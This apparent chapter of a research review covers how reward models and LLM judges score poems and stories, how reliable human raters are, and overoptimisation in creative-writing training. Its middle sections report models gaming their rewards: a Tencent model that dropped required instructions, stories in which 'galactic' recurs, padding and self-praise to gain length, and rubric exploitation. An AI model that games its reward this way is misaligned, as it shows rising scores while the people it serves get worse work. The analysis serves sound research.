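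In the test, 26 evaluators familiar with European literature scored unlabelled poems from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. At most ten of them could have been original raters, so most were independent of the training. Ten poems from the trained model scored higher than ten from the untrained one on every quality. The largest gain was in Romanian style, at 0.38 points, and the smallest in depth, at 0.06. Five translated poems by Romanian poets scored higher still. The trained model reached about 92% of their score for grammar but only 76% for depth and 77% for creativity.

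An earlier experiment by the same group, on French-style poems, used RLHF instead of DPO. Raters ranked four poems at a time, three by the model and one a translation of a real French poem. A panel of 26 again preferred the trained model on all seven qualities, but this time depth had the second-largest gain, 0.35 points, and style rose by only 0.24. This difference is more likely to come from a few strong or weak poems moving the averages than from RLHF improving depth when DPO doesn't, because one test used only 20 poems per model and the other only ten.

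The stylistic change also shows up in simple counts. In the French-style experiment, the trained model used polite forms of "you" nearly four times as often as the untrained one, as a translator would when translating *vous*. The Romanian-style poems mention castles and the city of Timișoara, and their most common images overlap more with those of real Romanian poets. A reader who knows the literature would recognise these features, which make the poems more French or more Romanian but not necessarily better.

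It isn't clear that the ratings produced even this. Both projects fine-tuned the model on translated poems before using any ratings, then compared the final result with a model that had received neither kind of training. Fine-tuning on 79,000 characters of translated Romanian poetry would probably be enough to teach a model to mention castles. The senryu team avoided this problem by testing the model before and after training it on ratings. The Chinese results include no such test, so they show that the whole procedure worked to some extent, but not how much the ratings contributed.

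### Critics in place of raters

Two experiments from 2026 replaced human ratings with other kinds of criticism. *Creating a digital poet* argues that large batches of examples or scores are a poor way to teach poetry, and describes something like a poetry workshop instead. In fourteen sessions of about two hours each, spread over seven months, researchers discussed principles of good poetry with a language model, had it write poems that applied them, and responded to the results. The teaching took place in conversation, so it is not learning from ratings in the sense used here. But it addresses the shortage of information that Branwen ran into, because a critic in conversation can explain an objection.

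*SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of the GRPO method, includes poetry among its tasks and evaluates the poems with another language model. That model is prompted to act as an expert critic trained in several schools of literary theory, and it scores each poem on seven qualities. The paper uses human ratings only to check the model's scores. One person scored 30 poems without knowing which method had produced them, and the correlation with the model's scores was 0.74, compared with 0.89 for summaries of meetings. With only 30 poems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.87. The model would be a decent substitute for this reader at the upper end of that range, but at the lower end most of the variation in the reader's scores would be unrelated to the model's. Another reader might agree with the model less or more.

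## How well can a reward model predict which piece of writing people prefer?

A model trained on ratings learns mostly from the reward model's predictions of what people like. Researchers test these predictions on preference pairs held out of the reward model's training. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives a higher score to the piece people preferred, and random guessing would get 50%.

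### Votes on Reddit stories

Users of the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts post stories in response to prompts and vote on one another's work. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) turned these votes into 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing. They kept only stories with at least ten upvotes. The winner of each pair had to have clearly more votes than the loser despite being posted later, so extra time to collect votes couldn't explain the win. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team removed pairs until length favoured neither side. The filtering and length correction helped. Small reward models trained on much larger sets with looser filters levelled off at 65% or 70% accuracy, and without the length correction they mostly picked the longer story.

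With the full filtering, the best ordinary reward model reached 78% accuracy. The best generative reward model, which reads both stories and writes its verdict as text, did about as well. Among general-purpose models not trained on these votes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate, at 73%.

Fein and colleagues note that upvotes depend on humour, the time of posting, social dynamics and the author's reputation as well as quality. They also read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a surprising twist or a clever punchline. One winner, written to a limit of 50 words, follows a singer through a triumphant performance and ends with her washing her hair. Extended world-building was more common in losing stories. These preferences are reasonable for readers browsing short stories on a forum, but a reward model fitted to them may be poor at judging novels.

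A reward model used in training also has to score machine-written drafts, which is a different task. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed crowd workers the stories that their reward model had scored highest and lowest. The workers chose the high-scoring story only 56.4% of the time, even though the best and worst of 64 should be the easiest to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that rate corresponds to a reward gap of about a quarter of a point. The reward model's accuracy was also only between 47% and 54% on four of five other sets of writing comparisons, which consist largely of AI-generated text, and 67% on the fifth. Some of the drop in the crowd-worker test may be because readers don't care much which of two similar drafts they get.

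### What 78% means when readers disagree

Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer a goldfish poem with a joke to one in couplets. A reward model that picks the poem with the joke will match a randomly chosen rater only 73% of the time, and no model can do better. The highest possible accuracy at predicting individual choices is therefore the average percentage of raters in the majority, across all the pairs compared. A score of 78% is close to the maximum if that average is 80%, but well below it if the average is 95%.

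A Reddit vote combines many readers' opinions, so it shows the majority view more reliably than one rater's choice. Chance can still decide a close vote. The smallest winning margin that LitBench allows is 14 votes to 10, and if two equally popular stories shared 24 votes, the split would be at least that uneven more than half the time. The highest accuracy a reward model can reach on LitBench must therefore be below 100%, but nobody knows by how much.

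Accuracy also doesn't show which pairs the reward model gets right. If 90% of raters agree on each pair in one half of a test and only 60% agree on each pair in the other half, the highest possible accuracy is 75%. A reward model that always picks the majority's choice on the easy pairs and picks at random on the close ones would still score 70%. Yet it would be useless for choosing between two decent drafts. In training, the drafts all come from the same model and answer the same prompt, so many of the choices will be close.

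The type of error a reward model makes also affects what a writing model learns from it. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of drafts, but a consistent bias towards long stories pushes every update towards greater length. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different writing habits, and the only way to find out which habits each produces is to train a writing model against it.

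### Pairs without obvious mistakes

A reward model could score well on many tests by spotting errors, without recognising good writing. Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench to prevent this. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts in eight genres, including fiction, poetry and advertising. The team discarded texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, and rejected pairs with large differences in length. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, mainly for creative quality.

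Four ordinary reward models picked the preferred piece 52.7% of the time on average, and fourteen general-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a generative reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

The 81.8% accuracy that Ying and colleagues attribute to generative reward models is one model's result in one language. The three generative models they tested averaged about 65% across English and Chinese, and one scored 50.3% in Chinese. The best ordinary reward model scored 62.6% in English, about the same as the second-best generative model at 62.5%. With 1,200 pairs, 62.6% is far too high to be luck, so it is wrong to say that ordinary reward models as a group do no better than guessing.

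The published results also contain a probable copying error. The English scores for AceMath-7B, a reward model built for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a general-purpose one nearly four times its size, are identical in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth (48.0% and 49.0%). Their overall averages and standard deviations also match. Models this different are very unlikely to produce these results independently. Leaving out one of the two English averages raises the mean for ordinary reward models only from 52.7% to 53.5%, so the main finding still holds. But the duplicate weakens the claim that larger models do no better, because Skywork-Gemma is the large model in that comparison.

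The poetry scores are based on very few poems. Almost all the Chinese scores fit 11 pairs (18.2% is 2 out of 11), and nearly all the English ones fit 25. Ying and colleagues state that every category has at least 20 pairs in each language, which doesn't fit the Chinese figures. They describe AceMath's fall from 61.5% on Chinese role-playing to 18.2% on Chinese poetry as a catastrophic failure, but these scores are probably 8 out of 13 and 2 out of 11. If all 21 models had guessed on 11 pairs, one or two of them would typically have got at most 2 or at least 9 right. The English result for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B is more reliable, since 92% is 23 out of 25, but that is still a small sample.

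The team did not fully match the texts for length either. Preferred English texts average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this difference, as the medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. Even so, a reward model that gives higher scores to longer writing could gain some accuracy without assessing style.

Differences in training may explain why ordinary reward models averaged below LitBench's 78%. Fein and colleagues trained theirs on tens of thousands of stories from the forum that also supplied the test. Ying and colleagues used existing reward models as released, including one meant for mathematics. The comparison suggests that a reward model needs training on the relevant kind of taste, and that general training on helpfulness and correctness is a poor substitute.

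### Picking the best of four stories

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, reached a similar conclusion with a harder task. Each of their 1,133 test items contains four stories for one prompt, and the reward model has to give the best one the highest score, so guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o was the best existing model at 66.3%. Many dedicated reward models scored close to 25%, and one scored 14.9%. Their StoryReward-Qwen, trained on about 100,000 story pairs, reached 75.0%, compared with 53.5% for the model it started from. To put the right story ahead of all three rivals that often, a reward model would need to win about 91% of independent pairwise comparisons, so this score is not comparable with 75% on pairs.

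The "preferred" labels depend less on human judgment than the word suggests. Annotators fully ranked the stories in only 230 items. In another 394, four language models voted on the order and students checked the result, keeping the models' ranking when they couldn't decide. The remaining 509 items each include a story by a person, which the team presumed to be the best. Annotators only had to confirm this, and the team dropped items the annotators were unsure about. A reward model can therefore do well on almost half of the test by recognising human writing.

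Existing reward models did much worse on these 509 items because they tended to favour AI-written stories. Training a writing model to maximise their scores would push it further from human stories. But a reward model can learn to tell human stories from AI ones without learning to recognise quality. When Xia and colleagues first trained one on human stories paired with AI stories, its accuracy on the test was below 30%, probably because it had learned superficial differences between the two. They then replaced the human stories in those pairs with AI stories generated with access to the human version. Even the final model tends to choose stories with more extreme variation in sentence length than the ones labelled best, and the team suspects it treats this variation as a sign of quality.

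A smaller experiment gives better evidence that StoryReward is useful. A language model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, people ranked them, and several reward models each selected one. StoryReward's selection ranked below another model's in fewer than 30% of comparisons. It couldn't have done well by detecting human authorship, because a language model wrote every story.

### Does it help to reason first?

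In LitBench, training a generative reward model to write out its reasoning lowered its accuracy from about 78% to 72%. In WritingPreferenceBench, the best reward model was one that generates reasoning before giving its judgment. The models were trained to reason in different ways, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Fein and colleagues trained their reward model to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, a method called distillation. GPT-4.1 was right on only 70% of the LitBench pairs, so the reward model may have learned GPT-4.1's preferences along with its explanations. RM-R1 models also learn through reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts, so they can develop any reasoning that leads to a correct verdict.

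WritingPreferenceBench doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either. All three generative reward models reason before they judge, yet their scores range from 50% to 82%, so something other than reasoning must account for most of that range. The ordinary reward models differ from them in training data and underlying model as well as in method. Among the general-purpose judges, reasoning ability had almost no relationship with accuracy, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English.

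*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by testing the same model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched on and off. On 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, each shown in both orders, accuracy was 61.6% without reasoning and 63.9% with it. That is a difference of about six pairs, which could easily be chance. Two newer models scored lower, GPT-5.2 at 52.7% and GLM-5.1 at 59.1%.

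Rewarding correct verdicts can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict, as *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. A model seldom solves a hard mathematics problem by luck, but when it chooses between two stories, bad reasoning leads to the right answer about half the time. *EnGRICH* addresses this with 12,000 comparisons for which people had written critiques. A second model learns from these which points a good critique should cover, and the reward model receives a higher reward when it reaches the right verdict and covers those points correctly. This improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks tested, including LitBench.

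The most likely explanation for the conflict is therefore that reasons help when training connects them to what readers care about, and add little or do harm when the model only copies them. To test this properly, researchers would need to train the same model on the same story pairs, once with no reasons, once with borrowed reasons and once with reasons it developed itself.

### Language models as judges of poems

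Lay raters can favour the poems that poetry editors are less likely to choose. In 2015 Carolyn Lamb and colleagues collected 90 poems: 30 from *Poetry*, a leading American magazine, 30 from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 from a beginners' forum where they had received no positive comments. Lay raters' judgements of quality correlated at −0.33 with this ranking of the three groups, so they tended to prefer the beginners' poems.

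In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) gave the same poems to two language models, 15 at a time, and averaged the rankings over 100 mixed sets. The correlation was 0.87 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.82 for GPT-4o. When the models classified each poem separately, which is closer to how an ordinary reward model works, the correlations fell to 0.57 and 0.62.

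The models may not have been judging the poems on their merits. The prompt asked for each poem's author and title next to its score, so the models may have seen the names, and some of the magazine poems may have been in their training text. They also rated the *Poetry* poems highest both for being unlike other poems and for being similar to them, so their scores probably reflected one overall impression whatever the question. That impression matched the editors' choices well, but it may partly reflect reputation or professional polish.

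Language models can also miss faults that are obvious to an expert. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025) had six small open models write Tang-style poems, which follow strict rules of tone and rhyme, and score one another's work. Experts also scored 150 of the poems. They gave Google's Gemma an average of 1.72 out of 5 for metre and rhyme, because many of its poems broke the rules and some contained English words. The model judges rated Gemma's poems almost as highly as Qwen's, which the experts considered clearly the best. Across all 150 poems, the correlation between the models' and experts' scores for metre and rhyme was only 0.20. For Gemma's poems alone it was −0.18, which is too weak to distinguish from zero.

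In tests for *Poller* (2026), GPT-4-Turbo gave interpretations of modern Chinese poems an average of 93 out of 100, while human judges gave 79. Generosity alone would not affect the ranking, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which of two poems wins. The Tang judges' mistake did affect the ranking, and they all made it, so using several models instead of one would not have revealed it. For the same reason, when two model judges in *SoftmaxGRPO* ranked competing training methods in a similar order on poetry, their agreement was only weak evidence that the order was right.

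These six judges were much smaller than the leading models, which may apply the rules better. Developers can also check tone patterns and rhymes with a conventional program and use the reward model for the rest. But the correlation with the experts was even lower for imagery and structure, at 0.10, and no conventional program can check those.

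## Do stories get better when a model is trained against a reward model?

Experiments have found that training a language model against an imperfect reward model can improve its stories, but that after a certain point the stories get worse while the reward keeps rising.

### Gains with human readers

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes RLCS, a method developed at Alibaba. The model receives character profiles, the plot so far and an outline, and writes the next part of the story. The team started with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that had extra training on story-related text. They fine-tuned it on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, then trained it using GRPO with a generative reward model. For each group of drafts, the reward model compared one randomly chosen draft with each of the others, which received +1 if they won and −1 if they lost.

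Annotators then compared stories written for 300 new prompts.

| RLCS compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained against an ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The first row is the best evidence that reinforcement learning helped, since both models had the same preparation. The win over Gemini, a leading commercial model of 2025, is harder to interpret because RLCS was trained on thousands of examples of this exact task and Gemini presumably wasn't.

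The ordinary reward model agreed with professional screenwriters on 54.1% of 500 test pairs, barely better than guessing, while the generative one agreed on 68.3%. Training against the ordinary one also seems to have improved the writing model little. With ties left out, applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the first two rows gives the trained model a win rate of only about 56% over the untrained one, which could easily be chance. In a fairer comparison, the team changed only the reward model in the RLCS procedure, and the version with the generative reward model won 62.7% of the time.

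It is less clear whose preferences the model learned. In the main text, Li and colleagues write that professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 story pairs and that the team added pairs on which several language models agreed. In an appendix, they attribute the preference data to language models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, but mention human judgements a few lines later. Gemini's low agreement with the labels favours the main text. When asked to explain them, it chose the labelled winner in both presentation orders for only about 1,400 of the pairs, roughly a third, and it would probably have agreed more often if it had helped to make the labels. Even so, an unknown share of the training signal came from language models, so RLCS is only partly a case of learning from human ratings.

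### Better writing that ignores the request

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used far more human data in *RLMR*. Their reward model, built at Tencent, learned from 200,000 pairs of texts that people had compared. They used it to train Qwen2.5-32B on 8,739 writing requests, which covered commercial and practical writing as well as fiction.

Training against this reward model alone improved the writing, but the paper gives two different figures for the gain on WritingBench, a benchmark scored by Claude 4 Sonnet. The text describes a modest rise from 6.14 to 6.35, while the results table shows a final score of 7.05. The model also improved in a second test, in which Claude 4 Opus compared its answers with those that human experts had picked as the best from six leading models. Its win rate rose from 3.9% to 8.0%.

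Meanwhile, the model became worse at following instructions. Its score fell from 74.8% to 68.4% on a benchmark of complex instructions and from 83.4% to 80.4% on one of simple, checkable instructions. One prompt asked for a doctor's reply to a grateful patient, beginning with a specified sentence. The trained model wrote a warm, detailed letter but left out the sentence. A reward model that scores only the quality of the prose would not penalize that omission.

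Liao and colleagues addressed this by adding a second model that checks the requirements and lowering the reward of any draft that breaks one. The size of the penalty depends on the group of drafts. Suppose three drafts have rewards totaling 19, and the one that breaks a rule has a reward of 8. Subtracting 4 from that reward lowers the group's average to 5 and leaves the draft one point below it, so training makes that draft less likely, however well written it is. With this change, the WritingBench score rose to 7.93 and the score for simple instructions to 86.7%, both higher than before any training.

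Human evaluators also preferred this version to the one trained on writing quality alone, choosing it in 45.5% of 200 comparisons. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which is exactly the figure you get by counting each of the remaining comparisons as half a win. That would be reasonable only if they were all ties.

### The rise and fall of quality

The Tencent model trained only on writing quality got the highest reward of all the versions, but it got worse at following instructions. This pattern is called overoptimisation, or reward hacking by many researchers. The reward model's score keeps rising while independently judged quality falls.

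In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how the quality of a language model's answers changes as the model is optimised against a reward model. Checking quality at every stage of many training runs would have required a huge number of human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general requests. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one.

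Quality, as scored by the large model, first rose and then fell. Simple formulas described the curves well:

best-of-n: gain in quality = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in quality = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Setting the slope of each curve to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b), and reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Best-of-n returns to its starting quality at twice its peak d, and reinforcement learning does so at 2.72 times its peak d.

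If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1, at a KL distance of 4, which takes about 150 drafts. A better reward model that halved b would double the maximum gain, but reaching it would take a KL distance of 16, or about 24 million drafts. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

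Random error alone wouldn't explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is a story's true quality plus unrelated noise, and both vary equally and follow a bell curve. The expected quality of a story that scores two points above average is then only one point above average. Half of the apparent gain is illusory, but choosing stories with higher scores still improves quality on average. For quality to fall, the reward model must be wrong in a consistent direction. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly when the writing is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout those data, the reward model may also favour answers so long that nobody would want them.

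Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more ratings delayed or reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly learned anything. A larger writing model gained less from the training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The KL penalty is supposed to protect against this problem, but quality at a given distance was the same with or without it, so it helped no more than stopping earlier would have. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

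Collecting more ratings helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the gain for a simplified case:

gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

σ is the spread of quality among texts, K is the KL distance, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the proportion of all texts that would be suitable answers to a given prompt. With p at its maximum of 1, 5,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.3σ, and LitBench's 43,827 allow 4.8σ. Nearly nine times as many ratings therefore raise the limit by about 11%. The proof assumes that the quality of one text says nothing about the quality of another, which is too pessimistic for stories, since a reader who dislikes one cliché will probably dislike it elsewhere. But experiments with real language models, again with a large reward model in place of people, closely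 followed the predicted pattern.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model, such as DPO. Using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well.

None of these experiments tested fiction, and all of them used a model in place of human judgement. Gao and colleagues also note that their set-up leaves out another source of error, the difference between what raters choose and what they really want. That difference may be large for stories, because people rate them quickly and may change their minds on reflection.

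### The galactic stories

Baldo and colleagues found the same rise and fall in short stories. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a released model that already follows instructions, for 200 steps against a reward model fitted to LitBench's Reddit votes. They checked its stories with an outside benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3. At each check, the model wrote 96 stories, and another language model, GLM 5.2, scored them on 22 criteria.

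The reward rose throughout training, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and had fallen to 54.8 by the end. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model writes out its reasoning before each story, and the share of these passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum where the prompts and votes came from, grew from 1% to 59%. The reward model never scored the reasoning, so training probably reinforced these mentions because they accompanied stories that scored well.

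A story about a galactic empire isn't necessarily bad. But the reward model scores each story separately, so it can't lower a story's score for having the same subject as the previous thousand.

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, which they call Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories, with a note of which ones the reward model favoured. It looks for faults that appear in the favoured stories and may add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every new story against the list, and the reward becomes

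reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A penalty stays on the list until none of the stories checked in a step has the fault it penalizes. The reward model's score is still the measure of quality, while the penalties discourage the writing model's most recent exploits.

The story run produced fifteen penalties. One is for dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself, another is for villains who abandon their beliefs after one short speech, and a third is for inflated stakes, such as a sheep that keeps a continent from being destroyed. In another story, a cereal mascot called Toby later becomes "the Tiger".

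Some of these faults may have come from the Reddit readers' tastes. Winning stories in LitBench often had a surprising twist, and one penalty is for a twist revealing that the guilty hero had secretly saved many lives. Readers may enjoy that ending once, but it becomes a formula when a model learns that it earns a high reward. Other faults probably come from gaps in the data. As early as step 15, GLM found that some favoured stories had garbled phrases and stray foreign characters mid-sentence. People seldom post such stories, so the reward model would have had few votes from which to learn to score them low.

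With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. Unlike the benchmark, the reward model favoured the run without penalties, scoring its stories 1.26 points higher on average late in training. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap amounts to a prediction that readers would choose those stories over the penalised model's about 78% of the time.

The higher benchmark score may partly reflect GLM's biases, since GLM both proposed the penalties and judged the results. In a parallel experiment on clinical counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models judge the same conversations, and both agreed that the penalties helped, but they didn't repeat this check for stories. The fall from 58.9 to 54.8 is more convincing, because GLM played no part in training that model. However, a peak is the highest of many noisy measurements, so it tends to be a little too high. Averages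 over the last quarter of training avoid this problem, and they were 56.0 without penalties and 60.8 with them. A language model produced all of these scores, though, and no human readers checked whether the galactic stories were worse.

An alternative is to correct the reward model, which Baldo and colleagues tried only for counselling. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. Each new pair compared a reply that had none of the known faults with a reply that had at least one. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% compared with 78.5%). As before, training against it raised quality at first and then lowered it, but most of the faults that appeared were new.

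This doesn't show that fresh human ratings would fail, because the new labels came from the list of penalties and the old reward model, and no clinician had judged those pairs. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that new ratings would help, because dividing the same distance into k rounds, each with a newly fitted reward model, should add b × d × log k to the final quality. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, and Gao and colleagues hadn't tested it.

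### Longer stories

Length is the easiest shortcut to measure. When Liao and colleagues trained only for writing quality, the average response grew to more than 1,400 tokens. They believe this growth explains much of the decline in instruction following. Long responses can break a prompt's word limit even when they are well written.

The extra text can be explanation or praise of the story rather than part of it. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes writing models that add such passages because reward models tend to favour them. These passages made up 22% of the text in responses from a model trained against an ordinary reward model, but less than 5% for a model trained with a generative reward model. The second model's responses were also about 30% shorter.

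*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that this preference can come from the raters, who may associate length with thoroughness without noticing. The problem is harder to diagnose in fiction, because a longer story may have room for better characters and a fuller plot. Readers can tell whether the extra length is development or padding, but not from the word count alone.

Balancing the data for length doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. LitBench's pairs were balanced so that length favoured neither side, yet two of the fifteen faults in Baldo and colleagues' list are explicitly about excessive length, and several others describe padding, such as epilogues that repeat the theme after the story has ended. The pairs contain stories that people posted on Reddit, so they give the reward model little guidance about a story with three epilogues, which few people would post.

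Developers can also correct for length during training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a general chatbot's average answer doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens under ordinary reinforcement learning. With a correction that rescales the reward, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the model's score on a chat benchmark still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. But a model trained with a length correction may still learn other ways to raise its reward without improving its answers. In the DPO experiments, a length correction didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

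### Do written rubrics avoid the problem?

Some developers use a written rubric instead of a trained reward model. A language model acting as judge checks a story against a list of criteria, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria the story meets. One advantage is that people can read a rubric and argue with it. *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on training models to write long stories, adds that a reward model can go out of date as the writing changes during training.

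Early results for creative writing are promising. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) finds that training on a language model's yes-or-no verdicts is simpler than training against a reward model and generally works better. *Writer-R1* (2026) scores each criterion separately and uses the total as the reward. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) starts with short stories that both an expert and a weaker judge have graded. A language model compares the grades and writes a rubric intended to help the weaker judge rank stories as the expert would.

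More detailed evidence on long training against a rubric comes from medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined criteria that a model's answers had newly met, according to the judge used in training. With a weak judge, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these successes early in medical training and 65% later. The weak judge often accepted answers that met only half of a criterion or were merely on the right topic. With a stronger judge, the panel rejected only 15% to 21%, and the share didn't grow.

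But a strong judge didn't make the answers better overall. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because about 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. A model can raise its score under such a rubric by adding material.

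The way a rubric combines its criteria creates another weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can miss the most important criterion and make up the loss with several easy ones. In a story, vivid description, natural dialogue and a memorable first line could similarly make up for an ending that makes no sense. The judge may also have biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known biases and reproduced the exploitation of those biases under controlled conditions.

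*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random subset of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time. All drafts for a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Without dropout, a science model's score from a stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak, and its answers late in training were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists. Ignoring about half of the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training begins, which could be combined with methods like dropout.

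These experiments used factual answers and language models as judges, so the numbers may not carry over to fiction, but the imbalance between including and avoiding probably does. A rubric can easily reward sensory detail, a distinctive narrator and a surprising ending, and a model can supply all three in every story. It is much harder to list in advance everything that a good story leaves out. To cover some of these faults, *POLARIS* compares machine-written stories with human ones and marks stories down for problems such as predictable plots and clichés. Baldo and colleagues' penalties mark down faults during training, but GLM can describe a fault only after it has appeared in several stories, and by then the reward model has already begun to reinforce it.

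## Whose taste do the ratings record?

A reward model learns the taste of whoever supplied its ratings. In the experiments so far, the ratings came from Reddit readers, tanka fans, crowd workers, screenwriters and other language models. The choice of raters matters because readers often disagree about poems and stories, and some of their disagreements follow a pattern.

### Unsigned poems in Cambridge

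In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students, most of them studying English, batches of poems without the authors' names. They had about a week to read each batch and write comments on it. Richards published the results for thirteen poems in *Practical Criticism* (1929). More students disliked the poems by John Donne, Gerard Manley Hopkins and D. H. Lawrence than liked them. A sentimental poem by Geoffrey Studdert Kennedy, an army chaplain, got more praise than blame.

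Richards traced many of these verdicts to particular reading habits. Some students hadn't understood the poem's literal meaning. Others based their verdicts on a private memory that a line had stirred up, a stock feeling about the subject, or a preconceived rule about how poems should rhyme and scan.

Richards measured the students against his own judgement, and a reader can dislike Lawrence's "Piano" for good reasons. But the students also contradicted one another, and they were better prepared than most of the people who rate text for AI companies.

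### Do lay raters agree with experts?

The Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile described in 1982, uses a panel of judges instead of a single critic. A group of people all do the same creative task, such as writing a short poem. Experts in the field then score every piece for creativity, without being given a definition of it. They work alone, see the pieces in different orders, and rate the pieces relative to one another, not to an ideal. If their scores agree well enough, researchers use each piece's average score as the measure of its creativity.

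The usual measure of agreement is the reliability of the panel's average:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two of them. Ten judges with r = 0.33 give a reliability of 0.83, which researchers generally consider good. So a panel can be reliable even when its members agree only loosely.

James Kaufman, John Baer, Jason Cole and Janel Sexton used the technique in 2008 to compare 10 expert raters with 106 lay raters on the same 205 poems. The experts' average rating had a reliability of 0.83. The average of ten lay raters would have had a reliability of only 0.58, but the average of all 106 reached 0.94. The lay and expert averages had a correlation of just 0.22. Correcting for the unreliability of both averages raises this only to about 0.25, so noise explains little of the disagreement. The lay raters had a stable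 collective taste that was mostly different from the experts'.

Hiring more lay raters makes the data more consistent without bringing it closer to what experts would choose. Lay raters and experts may agree more about stories. When Kaufman, Baer and Cole repeated the comparison with short stories in 2009, the correlation was 0.71.

Lay raters in the 2015 study by Carolyn Lamb, Daniel Brown and Charles Clarke tended to prefer the beginners' poems to those from *Poetry*. This result may differ from Kaufman's weakly positive one because of the poems used. *Poetry* prints poems for experienced readers, and lay raters who mark poems down for being hard to follow will tend to rank them last.

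### ChatGPT against famous poets

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh found a similar pattern in a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*. They took five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT 3.5 write five more "in the style of" each poet. They used the first five it produced rather than selecting the best.

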